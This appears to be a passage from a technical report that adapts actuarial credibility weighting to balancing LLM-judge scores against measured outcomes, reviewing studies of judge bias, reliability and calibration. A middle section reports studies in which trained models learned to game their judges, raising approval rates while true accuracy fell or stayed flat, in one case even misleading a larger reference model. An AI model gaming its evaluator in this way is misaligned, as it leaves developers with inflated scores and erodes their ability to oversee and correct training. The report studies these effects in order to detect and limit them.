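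The limits come from a small set of human labels. Suppose that in the earlier sample of 100 audits, the judge approved 14 of the 36 failures. If every approval rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 75% chance that the true rate for failures is between about 0.31 and 0.49. The method then looks for the overall failure rate that best fits all the human labels and judge verdicts, while keeping the approval rate for failures within that range. The range narrows as labels accumulate.

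On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe chatbot answers, this method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of methods such as prediction-powered inference. The gain was largest with few labels. The gain grew to as much as 23% and just over 30% when the researchers split the cases into three groups by the judge's confidence and estimated separate rates for each. The judge's error therefore varied a good deal even within one task.

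Shen and colleagues prove that if a developer fixes the judge's rates at slightly wrong values, the resulting bias remains no matter how much data the developer collects. When failures are rare, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good work matters most. If 5% of answers are failures, an error in that rate causes 19 times as much bias as an equal error in the rate at which the judge catches failures. The proof covers only fixed values, and the researchers rely on experiments for the version that uses ranges.

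### Calibration lines and grader effects

Judges that score on a scale can also have a bias that depends on the score. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, Morandi (2026) models it with a straight line:

reference score = α + β × judge's score + error.

Here α corrects the general level and β corrects a judge that stretches or compresses the scale. The spread of the remaining errors serves as τ. The model is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each parameter. It is also hierarchical, so when a judge applies several scoring guides, the model pulls the estimates for each guide towards their common average. The pull is strongest where data are scarce, much as credibility weighting pulls a small client's rate towards the class rate.

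Morandi tested the straight-line correction on 1,700 answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 5. The judge was simulated with a formula that made GPT-4's scores about 0.7 points too low on average and added noise, a curve and a bonus for some long answers. With 100 paired scores, the correction cut the average error from 0.71 to 0.04 points, and the average absolute error on a single answer from 0.74 to 0.36. Raising the number of pairs to 1,500 didn't help, because a straight line can't follow the curve. A small neural network could follow it, and reduced the average absolute error to 0.32.

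A hundred pairs seem to be enough to measure a judge's general level, since the error left in the average had a standard deviation of only 0.04 points over 50 repetitions. But a real judge may be wrong in ways that the formula omits. The experiment also couldn't test the hierarchical part, because it used only one scoring guide.

The slope β can also show when a judge needs investigating. Morandi recommends an investigation if there is more than a 5% chance that β is below 0.3, because correcting the scores can't fix a judge that weak. At β = 0, every item gets the same corrected score, which is just the class rate. The 0.3 threshold assumes that the judge and the reference spread their scores about equally. The slope equals their correlation multiplied by the ratio of the reference's spread to the judge's, so a judge that tracked the reference closely but exaggerated every difference fourfold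 would have a slope of about 0.25 and also be investigated.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more general tool. It uses regression models to explain each score by the grader, the model that wrote the answer, the question and other features such as length. The grader's coefficient corresponds to b. Separate terms for each combination of grader and question capture part of the item-level error, and other terms show whether a judge favours its own model family.

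One of their examples shows why the regression is better than a single measure of agreement. Human and AI graders scored answers to four questions, and Krippendorff's alpha, a common agreement statistic, came out below zero, which suggests severe disagreement. The regression showed that most of the disagreement came from the humans giving consistently higher scores. After the researchers removed that difference, agreement was much better. All the data were simulated, so the example shows that the method can find this kind of bias but doesn't show how common such biases are. The coefficients are also in arbitrary units, so a developer has to convert them into predicted scores before using them to calculate K.

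### Reliability without outcomes

Measuring outcomes is expensive, but a developer can measure part of a judge's error without them by having it score the same answers repeatedly. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) did this with two older OpenAI models on 29 questions and found that 44.7% of the variance in their scores came from differences between repeated scores of the same answer. A developer can average out that noise. The paper attributes the other 55.3% to real differences in quality, but that share would also include any error a judge repeats each time it scores the same answer.

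Another way to measure the judge's error is to use a reliability coefficient from educational testing. Such coefficients typically divide the variance of true quality by the total variance, which includes error. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) calculates one for LLM judges and treats 0.7 as the minimum for acceptable reliability. On this reading, a low value means the model is basically unfit to judge.

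In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects that the result depends on the sample as much as on the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a ten-point checklist and a known correct verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them and gave usable verdicts on 180. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the parts of a test rank those who take it, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. The judge was wrong on 4.7% of points, but a perfect judge would have had almost the same coefficient.

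The near-tie was partly luck, since the judge's errors clustered in a way that raised the coefficient. In Zhu's simulations, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality, even with the error rate fixed at 4.7%.

In the running example, reliability also depends on how much the skills' true success rates vary. With τ² = 0.01, reliability is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80 in a sample where those rates have a standard deviation of 0.20, but it drops to 0.20 if the standard deviation is 0.05. The judge passes the 0.7 threshold in the first sample and falls far below it in the second, although its errors are equally large in both. The shared bias doesn't affect either figure, because it adds nothing to the variance.

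The coefficients are useful to a developer who wants to rank a particular set of answers, because how much those answers differ matters for that task. Comparing several judges on the same set removes most of the problem of dependence on the sample. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* also varies the wording of the judge's instructions, which Zhu accepts as a way to learn something about the judge itself. But whether a judge meets a single cut-off such as 0.7 still depends on the sample.

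Zhu proposes using correct labels and reporting the judge's error rates. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the points that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1% of those it contained. On a scale from 0 to 1, these rates give a b of about 0.05 and a τ² of about 0.007, for a typical error of just under 0.10 (calculated here from Zhu's figures). The objection to ratios doesn't apply to these values, because they are absolute sizes. But they hold only for similar answers, because a judge that errs mainly by accepting missing points will inflate scores more for answers that lack more points.

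The ρ² that determines how many audits a developer needs is also a ratio. For the yes-or-no judge above, it falls from 0.33 when the agent succeeds 70% of the time to 0.17 when it succeeds 95% of the time, even though the judge's error rates stay the same. A pilot study on a weak agent would therefore overestimate how much the judge reduces the number of audits needed for a strong one.

A developer with several judges can compare them with one another. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses only the judges' ratings to estimate how well each judge separates good items from bad ones, and the combined scores this produces correlated better with human ratings than a simple average did. The method assumes that the judges' errors are independent given an item's quality, so it counts an error that all the judges share as quality. Disagreement between judges does at least prove that some of them are biased,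 and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that scoring more items doesn't reduce this bias.

### Good agreement and poor choices

Even a correct K can mislead a developer who uses the judge to choose between candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and compared its scores with reference scores included in the data. The correlation across all answers was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But picking the highest-scoring answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have achieved. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

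Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to good answers from every model and others to poor ones, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

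Asking the judge to compare answers directly reduced ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the task easier, and Landesberg found that the gains didn't always carry over to choosing among four answers.

When a developer compares two scores, b cancels, and so does any error that the judge makes on all answers to the same prompt. Only errors that differ between candidates affect the comparison, and their importance depends on how large they are relative to the differences between the candidates. A developer who wants to choose between answers to the same prompt should therefore subtract each prompt's average difference from its D values before calculating τ². The K calculated from all prompts pooled is right for estimating how good an answer is, but it can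 understate or overstate how much the judge's ranking is worth.

### One K or several

*S³Gym* (2026) provides a rare comparison of judgements with real outcomes across several kinds of task. Seven models played seven text-based games. Before each move took effect, the model predicted its reward, and the game recorded the actual reward without showing it to the model. This was self-judging, because the models predicted the results of their own moves, but the researchers could check all 116,117 predictions.

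The table shows how often a model predicted a positive reward and didn't get one, and how often it got one it hadn't predicted. The difference between these two shares is the bias in the predicted frequency of rewards. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, and the limit on K assumes outcome noise of 0.21 in every game and no item-level error.

| Game | Agreement | Predicted reward, none came | Reward came, not predicted | Bias | K at most |
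|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 0.67 | 0.291 | 0.044 | +0.25 | 3 |
| Chess | 0.50 | 0.365 | 0.139 | +0.23 | 4 |
| Nullify | 0.83 | 0.170 | 0.004 | +0.17 | 8 |
| Tetris | 0.85 | 0.151 | 0.002 | +0.15 | 9 |
| Snake | 0.88 | 0.110 | 0.011 | +0.10 | 21 |
| Minesweeper | 0.82 | 0.062 | 0.118 | −0.06 | 67 |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 0.88 | 0.032 | 0.087 | −0.06 | 69 |

The bias changes sign between games, and its size varies more than fourfold. Self-judging was worst where the reward depended on an opponent's hidden strategy or on the exact positions of several pieces. Agreement is a poor guide to K here, partly because most moves in some games bring no reward and are easy to predict. Snake and Plants vs. Zombies have the same agreement but very different values of K. Plants vs. Zombies also had the largest errors in predicted reward size, so its true K may be far below 69.

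A developer needs more than one K to cover all task types, but may not need many. If the limits in the table were the true values, a single K of about 15 would raise the mean squared error by up to 68% in the games at either end. Using two values, about 6 for the first four games and 39 for the other three, would keep the increase below 10% in every game. Two values can be enough because the error curve is flat, so a K within a factor of two of the right value is good enough for estimating single items.

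The researchers also tested whether models improved more after periods when their self-judgements had been accurate, and found a correlation of −0.01. Each measurement of improvement rested on only three games, so chance could have hidden a modest link. Still, the result suggests that although a better K improves the estimates, it may not help the agent improve.

A judge's reliability depends on the quality being judged as well as the type of task. Ahn notes that the most reliable judge of one quality, such as coherence, can be among the least reliable judges of another, such as relevance. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* therefore advises evaluating a judge on the specific task at hand. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) trains a separate model for every combination of judge, task and criterion to predict whether the judge's score for a particular answer will be close to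 a human expert's. A developer could use these predictions to give each item its own K, but would need a separate set of human scores for every combination.

Morandi's hierarchical approach needs less data. It would start a new task type with the K of the most similar tasks, then adjust that K towards the type's own value as paired scores and outcomes arrive.

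## Whether the judge's error stays constant

A value of K measured before training describes the judge's errors on the answers the model gave at that time. Bühlmann's formula assumes that a client's true cost stays the same and that the class rate stays equally accurate. Insurers can often accept both assumptions, since a machine shop's accidents don't depend on the class rate. In training, however, each update makes the model more likely to repeat behaviour the judge scores highly, whether the work is good or the judge overrates it. The judge's error can therefore grow even if the judge doesn't change.

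### How far and how fast the error grows

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this growth step by step. Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to solve school mathematics problems. Their only reward came from a frozen judge, which saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The trusted measure was the answer key for 200 problems kept out of training.

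The table shows the seven judges that trained the smaller model. The gap (calculated here) is the share of answers the judge accepted minus the share that were correct, so it estimates b. The last column shows how many steps the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers took to move 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%.

| Judge | Gap before training | Gap at step 150 | Steps to the 30% mark |
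|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.29 | 0.98 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.35 | 0.91 | 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.27 | 0.80 | 19 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.26 | 0.73 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.24 | 0.66 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.58 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.14 | 0.25 | 49 |

With the weakest judge, the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge came to accept every answer. With the strongest, accuracy stayed at 33%. When Wang used the answer key as the reward, as a control, the larger model gained 5.4 percentage points, which it had not done under any judge, but the smaller one gained only 2.2, which could be chance. The smaller model might therefore not have improved in 150 steps under any reward, though it wouldn't have got so much worse with the answer key. These judges were small, older models that gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first, so the speeds are weak evidence about the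 best current judges.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered mathematics questions, judged its own answers and trained on its verdicts. Within two rounds, its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy on 1,319 test questions stayed near 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the answer key, the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by asking for answers without written reasoning. In a similar test with reasoning, accuracy started at 84% and the final gap was only 9 percentage points.

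A judge's errors can take much longer to show up in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps on general instructions, which have no answer key. They took their trusted scores from a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and had also used its scores to train the judges. With judges that gave a score directly, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum of 9 from their judge, while their trusted scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

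With judges that reasoned before scoring, the trusted scores kept rising too, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then quickly. But when the researchers read over 100 outputs from one of the models trained this way, they found that it had learned to mislead gpt-oss-120b as well. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark with a different judge, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Developers therefore can't safely substitute a stronger judge for a measured outcome when checking how much a weaker judge's error has grown.

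The judge's error can grow without any change to a model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which one LLM rewrote the prompt of another, an agent that looked for defects, to raise its test scores. The share of the agent's explanations that a judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects. Runs lasted about five rewrites. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, so the percentages are rough, but a rise of 57 points is hard to explain by chance.

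### The judge's ability or the gap in ability

If the judge's error grows because the trained model is becoming too capable for the judge to assess accurately, K will need review whenever the model improves. If the growth depends mainly on the judge's own ability, choosing a better judge at the start matters more than revisiting K.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model started slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67% and soon passed it. The reward kept rising, but the judge's verdicts agreed less and less with the answer key, and the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With an even weaker judge, this happened sooner. That result fits both explanations, because weakening the judge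 lowers its ability and also changes the gap between judge and model.

Wang tried to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between judge and model by comparing different pairs. The gap was larger between the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge and the 0.5-billion-parameter model than between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter model. If the gap determined the speed, the first judge should have taken at least as long to reach the 30% mark, but it took 17 steps and the second took 45. Across twelve pairs, judges that had been better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended with less error (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation between final error and the gap was −0.30, which could be chance.

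Twelve pairs of judge and model are too few to settle the question, and the judge was smaller than the model in only one of them. A judge's size alone is also a poor guide to how well it resists accepting wrong answers. The acceptance rate for wrong answers rose 37% of the way to its maximum with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 67% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 85% with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

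Among good judges, accuracy before training may predict very little about how much b will grow. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter judge with written scoring guides but no reasoning scored 89.7 for agreement with the trusted scores, where 100 is perfect agreement. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3. The two would have had similar values of K, yet the trusted scores fell for models trained with the first judge and didn't fall for models trained with the second.

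### Slowing the growth

Kenton and colleagues slowed the growth of the judge's error by adding a critic, played by the same model, which argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the model peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when trained on the answer key. Part of the delay may be due to the training settings, because the runs with the critic used a learning rate four times lower and spent only half of each batch on solving problems.

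Zhou had the judge commit to its own answer before using the one under review. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%, and that share stayed at zero when Zhou trained the model with this kind of judge. The method requires that the judge can do the task itself and that answers are easy to compare, so it wouldn't help much with an essay or a business plan.

Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives the clearest case of a stable judge. Their judge, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. They adjusted these estimates using 1,024 labelled answers, then used them to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The gap between reward and truth stayed stable, and accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the same as when training with the answer key. However, when they trained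 only on problems the model usually failed, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17% of the time. The judge was also about 15 times the size of the model being trained, and 100 steps is short compared with the 700 or more that some judges lasted in Liu and colleagues' study.

Another approach is to update the judge as the model changes. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, tested this with ECHO, in which a critic writes advice on each attempt, the model tries again, and the critic earns a reward if its advice leads to a better attempt. The critic gives advice rather than scores, but it faces a similar problem because the model's typical mistakes changed during training. The table compares ECHO with a version whose critic never changed and with plain GRPO, for a 4-billion-parameter model.

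| Task | GRPO, no critic | Frozen critic | Co-trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household chores | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search questions | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Freezing the critic lowered scores by 8.3 points on average (the paper gives 9.25, which doesn't match its separate scores) and by 6.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model. On household chores and science experiments, the smaller model did worse with a frozen critic than with none. But the frozen critic also did not get the training that taught the other critic to give useful advice, and some of the loss probably comes from that rather than from advice going out of date. The shopping task is better evidence that advice goes out of date, because the frozen critic did well early on and fell behind later.

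Judges become less accurate even when nobody trains a model against them, because newer models write different answers. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older models to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers to olympiad-style problems. These judges were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Judges trained on the newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers, and at most 3.3 points less accurate on the old ones. Training the old judge further on new answers recovered much of the difference. The loss of accuracy on newer models' answers is far smaller than the growth in error that Wang and Zhou measured.

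### A shrinking K

If b grows from 0.10 to 0.20 in the running example, the judge's mean squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and K falls from 10.5 to 4.2. Outcomes then reach a weight of 0.9 after 38 observations instead of 95, so the shift away from the judge should speed up as training goes on. This increase in b is mild by the standards of Wang's table, where the gap for even the best judge grew by 0.11.

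| Outcomes, n | Judge bias, b | K | Weight on outcomes, K updated | Weight on outcomes, K left at 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.125 | 8.2 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.150 | 6.5 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.200 | 4.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

After 20 outcomes, the old K leaves a bias of 0.069 in the estimate, twice the 0.035 that the updated K leaves. The mean squared error for a single item is only 20% higher, for the reason given in the previous section, but averaging over many items doesn't reduce the extra bias. A bias correction can also become outdated. If a developer measured the original bias and still subtracts 0.10 from every score, a bias of 0.10 remains, so the right K is 10.5, not the 21 that would be right for a fully corrected judge.

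The growth does have a limit. Zhou points out that the gap between a judge's pass rate and the true success rate can't exceed the failure rate, because a judge can do no worse in that direction than approve everything. For an item with success rate θ, such a judge has a squared error of (1 − θ)² and outcomes have variance θ(1 − θ), so (as derived for this report)

K = θ / (1 − θ).

The ratio of successes to failures is 19 for an action that succeeds 95% of the time, 2.3 at 70% and 0.25 at 20%. An overgenerous judge is therefore most dangerous for work that usually fails. If training lowers the success rate, as it did with Wang's weaker judges, the possible error grows.

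A timetable is easier to justify when the judge's error grows, because the judge gets worse with every training step, including steps that bring no outcomes, and a count of outcomes misses some of that decline. But in one set of experiments with the same small model, the 30% mark came anywhere between 13 and 49 steps. A timetable tuned with one judge could therefore be several times too slow for another.

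### Discounting old outcomes

Outcomes go out of date too. If training raises a skill's success rate from 60% to 80%, the average of all its outcomes will lie between the two and rise only slowly toward 80%. The usual remedy is to discount older outcomes by multiplying their weights by a factor δ below 1 each time a new one arrives, so the weights from newest to oldest are 1, δ, δ² and so on.

Discounting limits how precise the record can become. The weights add up to 1/(1 − δ) and their squares to 1/(1 − δ²), so the variance of the weighted average approaches

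σ² × (1 − δ)² / (1 − δ²) = σ² × (1 − δ) / (1 + δ).

A plain average of n outcomes has variance σ²/n, so the discounted record is never more precise than a plain average of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) outcomes, which is 39 for δ = 0.95. With K = 10.5, the weight on outcomes never exceeds 39/49.5 = 0.79. The judge's bias of 0.10 therefore leaves a bias of at least 0.021 in the estimate, however long the developer waits.

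| Discount, δ | Most outcomes the record is worth | Highest weight on outcomes | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | unlimited | approaches 1 | approaches 0 |
| 0.99 | 199 | 0.95 | 0.005 |
| 0.95 | 39 | 0.79 | 0.021 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 0.64 | 0.036 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0.46 | 0.054 |

When outcomes lose their value quickly, a developer therefore never stops relying on the judge, so measuring the judge's bias and updating K both matter more. If b doubles to 0.20 and the developer keeps the old K, the permanent bias doubles to 0.042. If the developer lowers K to 4.2, the weight on outcomes can rise to 0.90 and the permanent bias is 0.019, slightly less than before b doubled.

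These weights are still too high if the item is changing, because they account for noise in the record but not for the record being out of date. A discount of 0.95 is the best choice when the success rate drifts at random by about 2.3 percentage points between outcomes. (The variance of the drift is then σ²(1 − δ)²/δ, by a standard result for tracking a moving quantity.) The lag then adds about as much error as the noise does, so the record is only as informative as 20 outcomes would be without drift. Its weight should not exceed 0.66, which leaves a bias of 0.034.

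Steady discounting of earlier outcomes suits gradual change. When a developer replaces the model, it makes more sense to cut the weight of all earlier outcomes at once, by an amount that depends on how different the new model is.

### Estimating the discount and the weight together

Insurers often choose the discount by judgement. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* estimates it from the data, together with the credibility weight. The client's own record becomes

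own record = Σ λᵏ⁻¹Cₖ / Σ λᵏ⁻¹Eₖ,

where Cₖ is the client's claims k years ago, Eₖ its exposure in that year and λ the yearly discount. The weight on this record follows an S-shaped curve,

Z = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − c × log E)),

where E is the client's total exposure over the years considered. With c = 1 and a = −log K, this is exactly E/(E + K), the usual formula. The model then searches for the values of λ, a and c that best predict the following year's losses. It can tell a strong discount from a low weight because λ changes how much each year counts relative to the others, while Z changes how much all of them count together.

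The paper tested the model on ten years of commercial vehicle results from 96 American insurance companies, treating each company as a client and holding back the last two years. Prediction error was 25% lower than with the standard formula (90% interval 7% to 42%). The estimated discount was 0.60 for small companies, 0.84 for medium ones and 0.13 for large ones. A large company has enough claims in one year to give a fairly precise figure, so older years add mostly outdated information. Small companies need several years of claims to average out the noise.

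The fitted weights on the companies' own records were between 0.61 and 0.67 for companies of all sizes, while the standard formula would have given a typical large company 0.93. One would expect this kind of ceiling on the weights if old experience loses its value.

Estimating the parts separately did nearly as well overall, with an error within about 2.5% of the joint model's. But adding a discount to a K already chosen for each size group raised the error for small companies by 34%. Those companies' records already had a weight of about 0.8, so a discount that fitted the earlier years but not the later ones changed their estimates a lot.

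In an AI system, the same reasoning would give heavily used skills a short memory and rarely used ones a longer one. Z can also depend on other features in the model, so a developer could include the number of training steps since the judge's last update. The actuarial paper didn't test a feature like this. Its class rate is a fresh average of real losses, which doesn't become less accurate as clients respond to it.

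### Noticing a change and measuring K again

The judge's average score can rise because the model has improved or because the judge's error has grown, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. Adding a second judge may not help. Zhou had judges from other model families grade the trained model's wrong answers, and they also accepted more than before. Even a panel that passed an answer only if all three judges agreed accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44%.

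The developer therefore has to keep auditing during training and watch the difference between scores and outcomes. In the running example, one audit's difference has variance 0.22. If the starting bias is well known, about 170 new audits give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 at the usual 5% significance level. A rise of 0.40, which some of Wang's judges exceeded, takes only about 11, so large failures can be detected with few audits if those audits happen in time. Wang's runs produced 64 answers per step, so 170 audits within 15 steps would mean checking 18% of the answers.

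Some developers watch the correlation between scores and outcomes instead. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did so while training a model on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test cases fell from 50% to 33%, and the correlation between reward and truth stayed near zero over the whole run. A correlation near zero is a sign that the judge can no longer tell good answers from bad. But a bias shared by all the scores doesn't affect the correlation, so b could double without changing it. Both the average difference and the correlation are therefore worth tracking.

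Actuaries also check the blended estimates by fitting a line that predicts later results from them. A slope above 1 means that the estimates are too close to the class rate and the clients' own records deserve more weight, while a slope below 1 means the opposite. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* recommends investigating when the slope differs clearly from 1 in more than one review in a row. The standard formula's slope was 4.0 for small companies. A developer could run the same check on new outcomes, but would also need to check the line's height, because a uniform bias shifts the line without changing its slope.

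Wahi uses two safeguards that require fewer resources. The first is a set of test cases that the optimiser never sees. On a suite of 100 cases, scores rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the 19 hidden ones, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from memorising cases. However, if the same judge scores both sets, its errors can inflate both scores. The second safeguard is a case that no honest answer can pass, so a perfect score signals a problem. An accidental case of this kind revealed that a 100% score was wrong and the true pass rate was 68.1%.

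Once the developer has found a change, the method from the previous section gives a new K, but the calculation should rely mainly on recent audits. Discounting older audits raises the same difficulty as before. With δ = 0.95, the estimate of b would have a standard error of 0.075, too large to tell 0.10 from 0.20. With δ = 0.99, the standard error is 0.033, and if b grows by 0.10 over 500 audits, the estimate lags by about 0.02. A developer can use a slower discount here than for a single skill's outcomes, because audits of every skill contribute to the estimate of b.

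Between audits, a developer training against the judge should favor a lower K, because training tends to increase the judge's error. A developer who retrains or replaces the judge should also run new audits, and should move some of the weight back to the new judge if they show that it is better.

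## What goes wrong when outcomes are rarely observed

A developer may see the results of only a few of an agent's actions, because most users never report back or because checking takes an expert. A fixed timetable then shifts to measured outcomes too fast, as the example with 2% of outcomes visible showed. The evidence rule at least waits for outcomes, but it can still fail in several ways, and some of these failures don't improve with time.

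### Filling the gaps with judge scores

Suppose an agent has used a skill 10,000 times and the developer has seen 200 outcomes, or 2%. It is tempting to complete the record by entering the judge's score for the other 9,800 uses. The average of the completed record is then

0.02 × average outcome + 0.98 × judge's score,

which keeps 98% of the judge's bias. If the skill succeeds 70% of the time and the judge scores it 0.80, the record will average about 0.798. After another million uses at the same observation rate, the bias would still be 0.098.

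The completed record also looks much more precise than it is. A developer who treated it as 10,000 outcomes would calculate a 95% interval of about 0.790 to 0.806, which is far from the true rate. The evidence rule doesn't correct this, because with n = 10,000 it gives the record a weight of 0.999 and the judge almost none, even though nearly everything in the record came from the judge.

The remedy is to label each entry with its source and count only real outcomes in n. With n = 200, the outcomes get a weight of 0.95, the remaining bias is 0.005 and the typical error is 0.032. Prediction-powered inference can still reduce noise with the judge's scores for the other 9,800 uses.

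### Too few outcomes to estimate the judge's error

To find K, the developer needs the judge's mean squared error. The developer estimates it by averaging the squared differences between the judge's scores and the average outcomes, then subtracting the amount expected from outcome noise. With few outcomes, the estimate can be negative. Suppose a judge scores four skills 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.85, and in five attempts each they succeed four, three, four and four times. The squared differences average 0.004. The estimated noise variance is 0.225 per attempt, or 0.045 for an average of five attempts, so the estimated mean squared error is 0.004 − 0.045 = −0.041.

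A squared error can't be negative, so the usual fix is to set a negative estimate to zero. That makes K infinite and Z zero, however many outcomes arrive later. Knowing too little about the judge therefore leads the developer to give it all the weight.

This happens often. The table shows our approximate calculations of how often the estimate would fall to zero or below with five outcomes per skill, for the judge in the running example, whose typical error is 0.14.

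| Skills in the sample | Chance that K comes out infinite |
|---|---|
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 28% |
| 30 | 9% |
| 100 | under 1% |

If nobody revisits the mistaken choice of an infinite K, the error stays high. After 100 outcomes for a skill, the mean squared error is still 0.02, compared with 0.0019 under the correct K.

Actuaries pool data when they are sparse, which here means estimating a single K from many skills together. The developer should leave negative estimates unchanged until after pooling. Setting them to zero first would remove errors on the low side but not the high side, making the judge look worse than it is.

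Pooling across different models is riskier. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that using one calibration of a judge for several models can severely bias comparisons between them, and can even favour the wrong model with high apparent confidence. Sharing K is safer than sharing a correction for b, because a value of K within a factor of two is good enough for single items.

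The other remedy is a prior on the judge's error. Bühlmann allowed informed judgement where an insurer had no data, and a developer can start from the error of similar judges. If that error is 0.02 and the developer treats it as worth 20 skills of evidence, the four skills above give

(20 × 0.02 + 4 × (−0.041)) / 24 ≈ 0.0098,

and K is about 23. That is roughly twice the right value, which raises the mean squared error for a single item by at most 16%.

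A prior can't fully replace the missing data, though. Van Oirbeek and Verdonck (2026), in *Conditional Prediction for Macro-Level Claims Reserving*, forecast unpaid insurance claims from simulated tables of past payments. Their estimate of one parameter, which describes how regular the timing of payments is, was on average 31% too high with ten years of data and 89% too high with seven. With ten years, treating the estimate as exact made the forecast intervals contain the true value 6.4 percentage points less often. Averaging over all plausible values of the parameter recovered only about two of those points.

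### Outcomes for chosen cases only

Many systems block the actions that a judge rejects, so they observe outcomes only for the actions it approves. The earlier judge approves 95% of successes and 45% of failures. If an agent would succeed in 700 of 1,000 actions, this judge approves 800, of which 665 succeed. Of the 200 it rejects, 35 would have succeeded.

| Outcomes the developer sees | Number seen | Success rate |
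|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Approved actions only | 800 | 0.83 |
| Rejected actions only | 200 | 0.18 |
| 10% of approved and 80% of rejected actions | 240 | 0.39 |
| The same 240, weighted by 1/probability | 240 | 0.70 |

If the record includes only approved actions, its success rate is 0.13 too high, a larger bias than the judge's 0.10. More data won't reduce this bias, because the next 8,000 approved actions will also succeed about 83% of the time.

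These outcomes can't be used to correct the judge either. It gave all 800 actions a score of 1 and 83% succeeded, so it seems to be 17 points too generous. But subtracting 17 points from its overall approval rate of 0.80 gives 0.63, which is too low because the outcomes include the bad actions that the judge approved but not the good ones that it rejected.

The fourth row shows the opposite bias, which arises when people mostly inspect suspicious cases. The fifth row corrects it with the same weighting as PP-Rank, so each inspected action counts ten times if the judge approved it and 1.25 times if the judge rejected it. This works only if a random draw determines which cases to inspect and the system records each case's probability of inspection, because the right weights are unknown when inspectors follow a hunch.

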